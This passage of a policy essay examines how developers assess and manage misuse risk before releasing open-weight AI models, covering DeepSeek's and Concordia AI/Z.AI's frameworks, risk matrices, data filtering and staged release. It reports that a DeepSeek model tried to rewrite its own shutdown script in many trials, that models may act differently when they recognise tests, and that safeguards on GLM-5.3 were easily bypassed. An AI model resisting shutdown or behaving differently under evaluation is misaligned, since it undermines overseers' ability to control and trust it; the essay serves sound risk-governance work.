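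Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study has several limits. Wallace and colleagues probably exaggerated the lead of gpt-oss over rival open-weight models, because they did not modify the rivals. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they used fairly small collections of training material and simple tools. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. The comparison used only test scores, though someone misusing a model might care just as much about how easy it is to run or how often it invents facts. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit, took part in the four outside tests.

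Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, so they want developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk. Their result supports the warning, since gpt-oss was slightly ahead of earlier open models and the next release would be compared with gpt-oss.

Few developers have followed the example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most followed none.

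The tests are also immature. Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard procedure, that small differences in set-up can change the results, and that researchers have concentrated on one kind of modification and neglected others. Trying every modification is impractical, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip. These gaps could let a developer pass with superficial safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

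Zhang illustrates a more basic difficulty by citing the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. If one of the richest developers can't rule out such a risk, a smaller one should not treat a good test result as proof of safety. It also can't rely on the lack of a disaster so far, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rightly rejects as evidence that open-weight models are safe.

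### Attackers and defenders

Publishing knowledge or code can also reduce harm if it helps people defend against misuse more than it helps others commit it. Shevlane and Dafoe analyse this balance by looking at what each side would gain.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery themselves or heard it from one another, or if they can't understand the work or lack the other things they need to apply it. Those who gain most are capable enough to use the publication but not to produce it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

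The zone differs for each item in a release. A new idea mostly helps skilled groups that had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. In the speech group's assessment, the fraud gang of five is in the zone for the weights because it can run a model but would struggle to build one, while the lone harasser is outside the zone until somebody makes an app.

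The same questions apply to defenders. They gain little from a warning about an obvious danger, or from an insight they would soon have had anyway. Large technology companies, for example, employ many AI researchers and may not need an outsider's paper to see a threat to their own platforms. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

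The last two points make a good case for publishing a software flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Many AI misuses exploit social habits, which are much harder to fix than software. In 2019 criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, a habit that is nearly always useful. A company can update its software overnight, but it can't easily teach every employee and customer to distrust a familiar voice.

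The important difference between systems is how hard they are to fix, and some physical systems are as hard to fix as social ones. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. Fixing it completely meant replacing the systems one building at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Some researchers argue that publishing a model helps others detect its output. University of Washington researchers defended Grover partly on these grounds, having built the model to write fake news so that they could study the threat. But when they screened Grover's articles with their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting cloned voices on the telephone might also require monitoring private calls, and the system would sometimes flag genuine speakers.

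Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They argue from examples and did not measure how much publication helps attackers compared with defenders. They also leave out every benefit unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Their conclusion is a good reason to doubt that openness always helps defenders, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular model or piece of code should be released.

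Their contrast with software also needs updating, because models can now find software flaws. Someone who discovers a single flaw can warn the software's maker privately, but publishing a flaw-finding model gives everyone the means to find many flaws, and makers have to patch each one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. But defenders can also adapt an open model and run it on their own systems. Tse and colleagues think the result depends on whether defences spread faster than attackers gain access to better models. A developer can give defenders a head start, as Z.AI did when it let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

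### Without a testing budget

A university group can't afford to spend a million dollars imitating an attacker, and it usually doesn't have to. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed ones, and think simplified evaluation is enough for models well below that level. They also sort releases into green, yellow and red zones, which affect when a plan is necessary. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, from the AI security company Irregular, announces a three-step method, co-written by the company's head, for deciding whether a required evaluation is proportionate to the computing, staff time and disruption it involves.

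However, general capability is a poor guide to the risk of specialised models. The speech group's model is far less capable overall than a leading chatbot, but someone could still use it to empty another person's bank account. The group could learn more from three inexpensive methods.

A **proxy test** is a harmless task that requires the same ability as the misuse. For example, the group could play real and cloned recordings over a telephone line to 20 volunteers who know the speaker, with everybody's consent, and count how many mistake the clone for the real person. The danger is clear if 15 do, but even if none do, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. That is about one call in seven, which is enough to be useful to a fraudster.

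**Comparison with public models.** The group could give the same ten-second clips to the best free voice-cloning tools and play the results to the same listeners. It should compare the results separately for each language, because an average across the three would hide the larger increase in the two smaller ones. This takes little more work than the first test, and the group would no longer have to guess how well existing tools perform. The comparison should also include any improvements that an ordinary programmer could make to either model in a few days, because people may not use the group's model exactly as released.

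**Expert judgement.** Some of the missing numbers concern fraud rather than the model. A fraud investigator or a bank's security staff may know how many gangs work in a language, what they earn from a successful call, and whether better voices would attract more of them. The group will learn more by asking these narrow questions than by asking whether the release seems risky.

Before doing any of this, the group should commit to the descriptions of attackers it gave on the form. Otherwise it can respond to a worrying result by deciding that the attacker it tested was unrealistic. Zhang compares this commitment to medical trials, in which researchers register their analysis plan before they see the data.

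### Whether assessors agree

Two careful teams can assess the same model and reach different conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement over open models arose because researchers covered different steps of the assessment and made different assumptions without saying so. Results can also vary between tests. The modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 in OpenAI's own biology tests, but the two were about level in outside tests.

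Language models can rate thousands of releases inexpensively, using the same questions for each. However, in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that language models disagreed strongly with one another when rating potential misuse, and concluded that human evaluation is essential.

That finding doesn't show that people would agree any better, and there is little published evidence on whether they do. Tse and colleagues expect different organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because they tolerate different amounts of risk. That is legitimate, but an assessment should separate disagreement about whether to accept a risk from disagreement about how large the risk is.

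A group can check its estimate with little effort by having two people estimate the risk separately, using the same description of the attacker, comparison tools and test results. If the head of the speech group expects 3 extra frauds a year and the fraud investigator expects 30, they should report both figures and find out where they disagree. They may agree about how convincing the voices are and disagree only about how many gangs would use them, which the investigator could look into before the release.

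## When should the assessment trigger a management plan?

The head of the speech group expects 3 extra frauds a year and the fraud investigator expects 30, but the group cannot tell from either estimate whether it has to write a management plan. The rule needs a trigger that developers can apply to their own answers. The trigger could depend on the subject of the work, a risk score, the size of the model, its abilities compared with other models, or the risk that remains after safeguards. All five are in use somewhere, and each misses something important.

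### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | Requires a plan when | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject list | The work falls under a named topic, such as voice cloning | Known dangers, even ones the developer never considered | New dangers; harmless parts that become dangerous together |
| Risk score | Likelihood times severity reaches a set number | Any harm the developer can describe | Rare catastrophes |
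| Size or computing | The model or its training exceeds a set amount | The most capable general models | Small specialised models; code and datasets |
| Relative capability | The model matches named reference models at something dangerous | Releases that extend what the public can do | Slow increases over many releases |
| Residual risk | The risk is still high after safeguards | Releases with weak safeguards | Releases whose developers overrate their safeguards |

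A subject list takes a minute to apply, and two people will usually get the same answer. Biologists have long used such lists. A list would have been the most useful trigger for the drug-discovery company that had never thought about misuse. An entry for software that predicts toxicity would have prompted the company to consider misuse, whereas a score would have required its researchers to think of the harm themselves. But a broad topic such as "voice cloning" also covers defensive work, including detectors of cloned voices. A narrow topic can easily miss relevant work, and the speech group's clip-cutting script would probably not appear on any list.

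Size is even easier to check, and a developer knows it before running any tests. *Beyond the Binary* treats it as an imperfect but useful proxy for what a general model can do. Among the ten most-downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a size limit could at least separate the largest models from the smallest.

A computing threshold would not cover the voice-cloning model. If the group trained it for a month on one gaming computer, at roughly 10^14 operations a second, training would take about 2.6 × 10^20 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, nearly 40,000 times as many. A computing threshold is reasonable for a law aimed at a few large companies, but a rule for everyone who publishes needs another criterion as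 well.

### Scoring the voice-cloning model

A score suits the release form better because it can cover any harm the developer has written down. The usual method is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The assessor rates each harm from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiplies the ratings. In this invented grid, likelihood is the chance that the release causes the harm at least once within a year, and any score of 9 or more requires a plan.

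| Severity | 1: under 1% | 2: 1–10% | 3: 10–50% | 4: 50–90% | 5: over 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5: death | 5 (false emergency call) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: lasting injury | 4 | 8 (misread medicine dose) | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: loss of savings or reputation | 3 | 6 | 9 (fake political recording) | 12 | 15 (telephone fraud) |
| 2: distress or a small loss | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (harassment) | 10 |
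| 1: nuisance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Telephone fraud scores 15, so the group needs a plan. At least one extra fraud is more than 90% likely on both the head's estimate and the investigator's, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. Deciding whether a plan is needed often requires much less agreement than making a forecast.

The same coarseness can leave an unlikely catastrophe without a plan while a lesser harm requires one. A false emergency call that ends in a death is catastrophic but unlikely, so it scores 5 times 1, or 5. A fake recording of a local politician is moderately harmful and fairly likely, so it scores 3 times 3, or 9. Only the recording would require a plan. The speech group has to write one anyway because of the fraud, but a model whose only danger was the emergency call would not need one.

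The error comes from multiplying ranks as if they were quantities. Suppose a death counts as a loss of $10 million and the damage from the recording as $10,000. The expected loss is then $50,000 for the emergency call, at a likelihood of 0.5%, and $3,000 for the recording, at 30%. The emergency call has the lower score, but its expected loss is about 17 times as large.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically that this is a general problem. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Cox found that when the severe harms tend to be the rare ones, matrices may do worse than choosing at random. AI misuse usually fits this pattern, since petty fraud is frequent and mass-casualty attacks are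 very rare. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) found that arbitrary design choices in the matrices oil and gas engineers use could change which risk ranked highest.

These criticisms are strongest against using a matrix to rank risks or divide a budget. Deciding whether to require a management plan takes only a yes or no. A severity override, which requires a plan for any harm in the top severity row however unlikely it is, corrects the matrix's worst mistake. In practice, this means marking the cells that require a plan instead of multiplying likelihood by severity.

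The override could easily apply too broadly, because almost any program can be linked to a death through some chain of events. The form's existing field for the route to harm can prevent this if the override applies only when the assessor can write out each step there and give some evidence that it could happen. False emergency calls pass that test, since police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed a man after a hoax call in 2017. The risk that a leaf-sorting program leads a hiker to eat a poisonous plant is harder to dismiss than it sounds, but if the program was never meant to identify food, one warning in its documentation would probably be a sufficient plan.

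### DeepSeek's three levels

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, mostly under a licence that allows nearly any use. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of a policy whose trigger is a model's capability relative to other models. DeepSeek would compare each new model with both the strongest open-weight models and the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services.

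The comparison covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a system. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns each area its own level. A low average would therefore not exempt a chatbot that is excellent at breaking into computers.

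| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, consider staged release and get committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show and record a safety margin below the red line, and get committee approval; otherwise keep the weights private |

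A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable whatever the benefits. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red-line analysis adds a fixed limit to a system that otherwise only compares models with one another.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the process in the most detail. Evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. They then record severity, likelihood, sources of uncertainty, marginal risk, and contribution to cumulative risk. For an L2 model, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release.

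DeepSeek also assesses downloadable weights and hosted services separately, and tests every candidate for open release without the server's safeguards. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A company that tested only its hosted service would have measured the 12% rate and underestimated how often the published model does this without safeguards.

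An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at L2 or L3. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate safety must be independent of those who manage releases. This arrangement is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model, although everyone with a guaranteed seat still works for the company.

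If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The last option is the most interesting for an open-weight developer because it might let them publish most of the model.

L1 is the weakest part of the design because risk can build up gradually through releases that each seem acceptable compared with what is already public. If a careless rival publishes the weights of a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as dangerous and still be L1, with no red-line analysis. DeepSeek would record the cumulative risk, but the level depends only on the comparison with public models. Requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed capability threshold, whatever else is public, would solve most of this problem.

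L3 has a different problem, which is that "sufficient margin" is not defined numerically. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full analyses. Outsiders could see that the company had approved an L3 release but might not learn how close it was to the threshold. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary commitments of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

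It isn't clear whether the policy still applies. On 4 December, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and included screenshots of the page from both days. Guancha gave no reason for the removal and relied on copies that social media users had saved. ChinaTechNews later described the policy without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct it or may have changed its mind, so the three levels are better evidence of how such a trigger could work than of what the company will do.

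Even a fully enforced version would not cover the voice-cloning model. DeepSeek's definition of harmful manipulation concerns large populations and people who make highly consequential decisions, so it excludes a thief who tricks one pensioner at a time.

### Concordia AI and Z.AI's three zones

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, published in November 2026, covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, but its method for setting a threshold could apply more widely. Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider four factors together.

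One factor is the deployment environment: where people will run the model, for what, and under whose supervision. Another is the threat source, which is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, from a malicious user to an ordinary mistake. A third is the enabling capability, which is what the model makes possible without further safeguards, including after a skilled outsider has modified it. The last is societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen.

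A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another. If banks in one of the speech group's countries hold large transfers for a day and banks in another send them at once, the same cloned voice will cost people more in the second country. Nobody can restrict a public download to the better-prepared country, so the group should judge the release by the worse-prepared one.

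Tse and colleagues argue that this way of thinking leads to lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. Publishing the weights removes server-side controls that reduce the risk, and makes the model available to everyone at once, from ordinary users with a ready-made tool to well-funded teams with their own data and computers. The same capability is therefore more likely to lead to harm.

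The argument is convincing about which threshold should be lower, but it gives little basis for deciding how much lower. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that users can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it through the company's own service. The weaker hosted safeguards are in practice, the smaller the difference between the two thresholds should be. Open release may also strengthen society's defences, and Tse and colleagues allow for raising the thresholds if outside users prove good at finding threats. They ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This avoids the false precision of a matrix, but two honest teams could easily put the same model in different zones.

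| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, gives access only to vetted people, or hosts the model while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates again |

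The yellow zone is the closest match for a management plan, because the release can go ahead only if particular people do particular things. Open weights also cause the most difficulty in this zone, because many of the usual yellow-zone measures stop working after release. Tse and colleagues point out that tests can make the remaining safeguards look more durable than they are, so they want developers to report wider uncertainty about residual risk for open weights than for a hosted model.

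The two systems also differ on loss of control. DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate for it. Tse and colleagues exclude it from the risks they examine for open release because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek's choice is safer for a trigger, because a model that resists shutdown calls for caution whether or not publication adds to the danger, and the test costs little compared with training.

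### Two steps, as in data protection law

If the trigger is residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, developers could avoid writing a management plan merely by promising safeguards. The plan is where they commit to those safeguards, so the least reliable promises would never be written down. The speech group, for example, could rate its fraud risk as low because of its watermark, which is easy to delete. Residual risk still seems the fairest trigger in one respect, since a developer with excellent safeguards shouldn't need the same paperwork as one with none.

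The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two separate steps. Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, and set out measures against them. If the risk would still be high after those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it starts. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases, and can use its other powers, including banning the processing.

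In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection regulators interpreted Article 36 to mean that an organisation has to consult them only if it cannot reduce the risk enough. This is more workable than a literal reading. The article refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", the organisation in charge of the data, which taken literally could send nearly every assessment to the regulator.

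The same guidelines show how to decide that a risk is probably high before assessing it in detail. They list nine warning signs, such as sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and innovative technology. In most cases, two signs are enough to require an assessment, and one can be enough if it is serious. Counting signs is crude, but it is quick and doesn't require estimating probabilities.

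A publication rule could use this structure one stage later. Everyone would complete the short assessment. If the risk is high before counting safeguards, the developer would write a management plan. If the risk is still high with the plan in place, someone outside the project would have to review the work before its release.

The voice-cloning model scores 15 for fraud before safeguards, so the group writes a plan. The watermark hardly changes this, so a fully public release would still score about 15 and go to an outside reviewer. If the group gave the weights only to clinics, fraud would probably require a leak. Its likelihood might then fall to 2 and its score to 6, and the group could go ahead without the reviewer. The false emergency call would stay in the top row, because no safeguard makes a death less severe. For harms like that, the second step should depend on whether the plan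 makes the route to harm much less likely, as giving the model only to clinics does.

Under the GDPR, an organisation decides for itself whether its risk is high, both at the start and after planning its measures, so one that underestimates its risk may never consult the regulator. A publication rule that followed this precedent would have the same weakness. The GDPR regulator can at least investigate later and order the processing to stop, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a publication rule would depend more on getting the first assessment right.

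### How many mistakes a screen would make

Any trigger will make mistakes, and when dangerous releases are rare, most of the releases it flags will be harmless. Suppose that a conference receives 20,000 submissions, of which 200 (1%) are high-risk. A short screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 1,150 submissions, of which 160 are high-risk and 990 are harmless, and it misses 40 high-risk ones. These numbers and the variations in the table are illustrative.

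| Screen | Plans required | Truly high-risk among them | High-risk releases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,150 | 160 | 40 |
| Stricter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 3,160 | 190 | 10 |
| Original screen, then an hour of expert review | 342 | 144 | 56 |
| Original screen, if only 0.1% are high-risk | 1,015 | 16 | 4 |

About one in seven submissions flagged by the original screen is truly high-risk. If a plan takes two working days, researchers spend 2,300 days on plans, including 1,980 on plans for harmless work. The stricter screen catches 30 more dangerous releases but requires 67 extra plans for each additional one caught. If expert reviewers correctly clear 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clear 10% of the dangerous releases, expert review saves nearly 1,500 working days after counting the reviewers' time, but misses 16 more dangerous releases.

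A miss is usually the worse mistake, because the developer can't take back the weights and the people harmed had no say. A false alarm takes two days of a researcher's time, after which the developer can still publish. If that time costs $2,000, the original screen costs about $14,400 for every high-risk release it catches. A plan that stops one pensioner from losing her savings could save nearly that much.

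That comparison holds only while a false alarm does little harm. If the trigger meant a ban, the original screen would block 990 harmless pieces of research to stop 160 dangerous ones, and the lost medicines, tools and security fixes might easily outweigh the harm prevented. A loose trigger is suitable for requiring a short plan, but a measure as drastic as withholding the weights needs a much more accurate one. DeepSeek's design broadly follows this principle, since its strictest condition applies only at the frontier.

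The arithmetic also leaves out how researchers react to false alarms. Those who write six pointless plans will not put much thought into the seventh. One of van Miltenburg's respondents called even a question about misuse ridiculous, and a compulsory two-day exercise is unlikely to be more welcome. Some groups would answer the screen dishonestly or post their work somewhere without one, so a stricter trigger might catch fewer dangerous releases than the table suggests.

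Misses are hard to measure because authors complain about false alarms, but nobody reports a dangerous release that passed. If the conference carefully reviewed 500 random submissions from the 18,850 that the original screen cleared, it would expect to find about one of the 40 misses. Organisers would see plenty of evidence of false alarms and almost none of misses, so they would tend to loosen the trigger each year. Publishing the results of a random check would give them some evidence of misses, though it would take several years to learn much.

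The 1% rate of high-risk submissions is also a guess. If the true rate is 0.1%, only about one in 63 flagged submissions is high-risk, and the same screen is hard to defend. A venue could start with a trial in which authors answer the questions but don't have to write a plan, then set the threshold once it knows how many submissions the trigger would flag.

### When to assess again

An assessment describes one version of a release at one moment. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after a material change in the model's training data, later training, structure, tool use or autonomy, or in how people access it. This takes much less work than repeating the whole assessment. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek's policy also requires assessments during training, at deployment and at major updates, and an investigation if safety results are unexpectedly poor.

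The most important item on that list for small developers may be the change in access. The speech group could send its model to clinics after a favourable assessment, then post the same files publicly a year later, when the risk would be very different. Adding a smartphone app would also matter, because the lone harasser on the form could not use the model without one.

Other changes happen outside the project. Someone may find an easy way to remove a safeguard, publish a component that makes the model more dangerous, or report the first real case of misuse. Tse and colleagues add that developers should periodically check whether many small increases in capability have shifted the right threshold. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk itself changes. This test covers more than any list of technical changes, but it depends on the developer noticing the change, so a fixed review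 date is a useful backstop.

A new assessment can also lower the risk rating. If banks adopt a reliable second check on large transfers, the speech group may be able to publish weights that it had given only to clinics. Discovering that the risk is higher than first thought is less useful once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider community of platforms, users and defenders. The group could still stop updating the model, ask hosting sites to remove it, warn banks, and keep the training code or a better version private. Reopening the assessment is therefore most useful just before the next release, while the group can still withhold it.

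## What should the management plan contain?

When an assessment triggers a management plan, the plan should give each serious risk a measure to address it, the person responsible for it, a date, a test of the measure, and a sign that the measure is failing. A promise such as "We will monitor for misuse" is too vague, because nobody could tell six months later whether the developer had kept it. The plan should also give a contact for reports and the conditions for stopping or widening the release.

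This layout is an illustration, like the release form, but most of the measures for model weights come from published guidance. The table uses the example of an invented laboratory that is about to publish a program that finds flaws in online shops.

| Part | Vague entry | Entry somebody can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Misuse by hackers | Criminals scan small shops for flaws and steal card numbers |
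| Measure | Responsible release | Give the program to the makers of the five most common shop systems 60 days before anyone else |
| Owner | The team | Ana Ruiz; Tom Beck if she is away |
| Date | Before release | Makers receive it on 1 March; no public release before 30 April |
| Test | Makers informed | Run the program on the updated shop systems on 20 April and count the flaws that remain |
| Warning sign | Abuse | A card company reports thefts through one of the flaws |
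| Contact | The laboratory | An address that two people read every working day |
| Stop or widen | Review as needed | Publish if fewer than a tenth of the serious flaws remain; otherwise wait 30 days and test again |

The test and the final condition are the easiest parts to leave out. Without them, the laboratory could do everything it promised and still not know whether the risk had fallen. For example, it might send the program to all five makers on time and never learn that none of them had fixed anything.

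### Filtering the training data

The most durable protection for open weights so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. As Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text with material about biological threats removed. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, each a small update to the weights. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks.

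The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, according to Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. It also removed many harmless documents. Their review of several studies suggests that filtering works for removing a whole scientific field, but much less well for narrow topics or habits such as toxic language. The details of the filter also matter, since OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that the filter it had tried on that model was ineffective.

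A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' model answered questions about biological threats once it had a document containing the answers. Filtering may also be a poor fit for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A publication rule can also come too late, because a developer who first assesses the risk just before release would have to retrain the model to use the best measure available. The speech group could do that in about a month on its gaming computer. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training almost certainly won't retrain, so it needs a first version of the plan before training begins.

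### Safeguards added after training

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, forget a subject or resist later tampering, but these safeguards are much less durable. Their designers often report that a model withstood hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues say the best methods hold for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten training examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

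Since these safeguards have repeatedly failed when outsiders attacked them, the plan should name a tester who did not build the safeguard.

Even 10,000 training steps may not be much of a barrier. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The difficulty of finding suitable training material might stop an attacker, but nobody has established how difficult that is. When a developer estimates the remaining risk of a public release, it should therefore assume that refusal training reduces that risk only a little. It can assume a larger reduction from filtering a whole field out of the training data, if it has tested the result.

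A more precise approach would be to confine a dangerous capability to one part of the model and leave that part out of the release. This would make it much easier to remove the capability, as DeepSeek contemplates doing in its policy, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have confined capabilities this way only at small scale.

Developers rarely report using these measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight models of 2025. For six models, it mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, and for one (gpt-oss), it described tests against tampering. It did not mention tamper-resistant training, staged release, or ways to trace copies for any of the ten. Some developers may have taken these measures without documenting them, but then outsiders can't check the work.

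### Deciding who gets the weights

If no safeguard in the weights would last, the plan has to control who receives the weights. Developers have the most control when they host the model without offering a download. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have replaced every downloaded copy of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

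Hosting prevents users from keeping sensitive data on their own machines or studying the weights. Gated access preserves more of these benefits, and biologists have experience sorting users into tiers. But each recipient can leak the file, so the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each clinic that receives the voice-cloning model has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, eight clinics together have about an 8% chance and twelve have about 11%.

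Staged release is useful only if the developer decides in advance what to look for during each pause and what findings would lead it to stop the release. OpenAI's pauses in releasing GPT-2 produced evidence partly because outside partners had particular questions to study.

Engineers are working on compromises between hosting a model and letting users download it. One is to put part of the model on the user's computer and keep the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how easily an outsider could reconstruct the private part. Another is to publish an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has prepared. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the largest open-weight models are thousands of times larger.

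### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.AI used staged access for GLM-5.3, a language model with 753 billion parameters that it had trained to find software flaws. According to Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* model card, the model's cyber skill then grew faster than the company expected, especially in turning flaws into working attacks. On one test of that ability, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for the previous version.

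On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled settings. Paying customers got access next. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists subscriptions and an interface for programmers that were available before the weights. Z.AI published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 August and those of the full model a day later.

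The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) says the tests found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These were sensible ways to help defenders first.

Much less public evidence exists about the safeguards. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the training carries over to downloaded weights. Z.AI described the two weeks as a comprehensive safety assessment in a public statement (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). But the model card reports capability scores and no safety test results, so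 outsiders can't tell what result would have extended the delay. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the two weeks achieved.

A month after the release, researchers at Anthropic found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison, but the result fits the wider evidence that such safeguards are weak in open-weight models.

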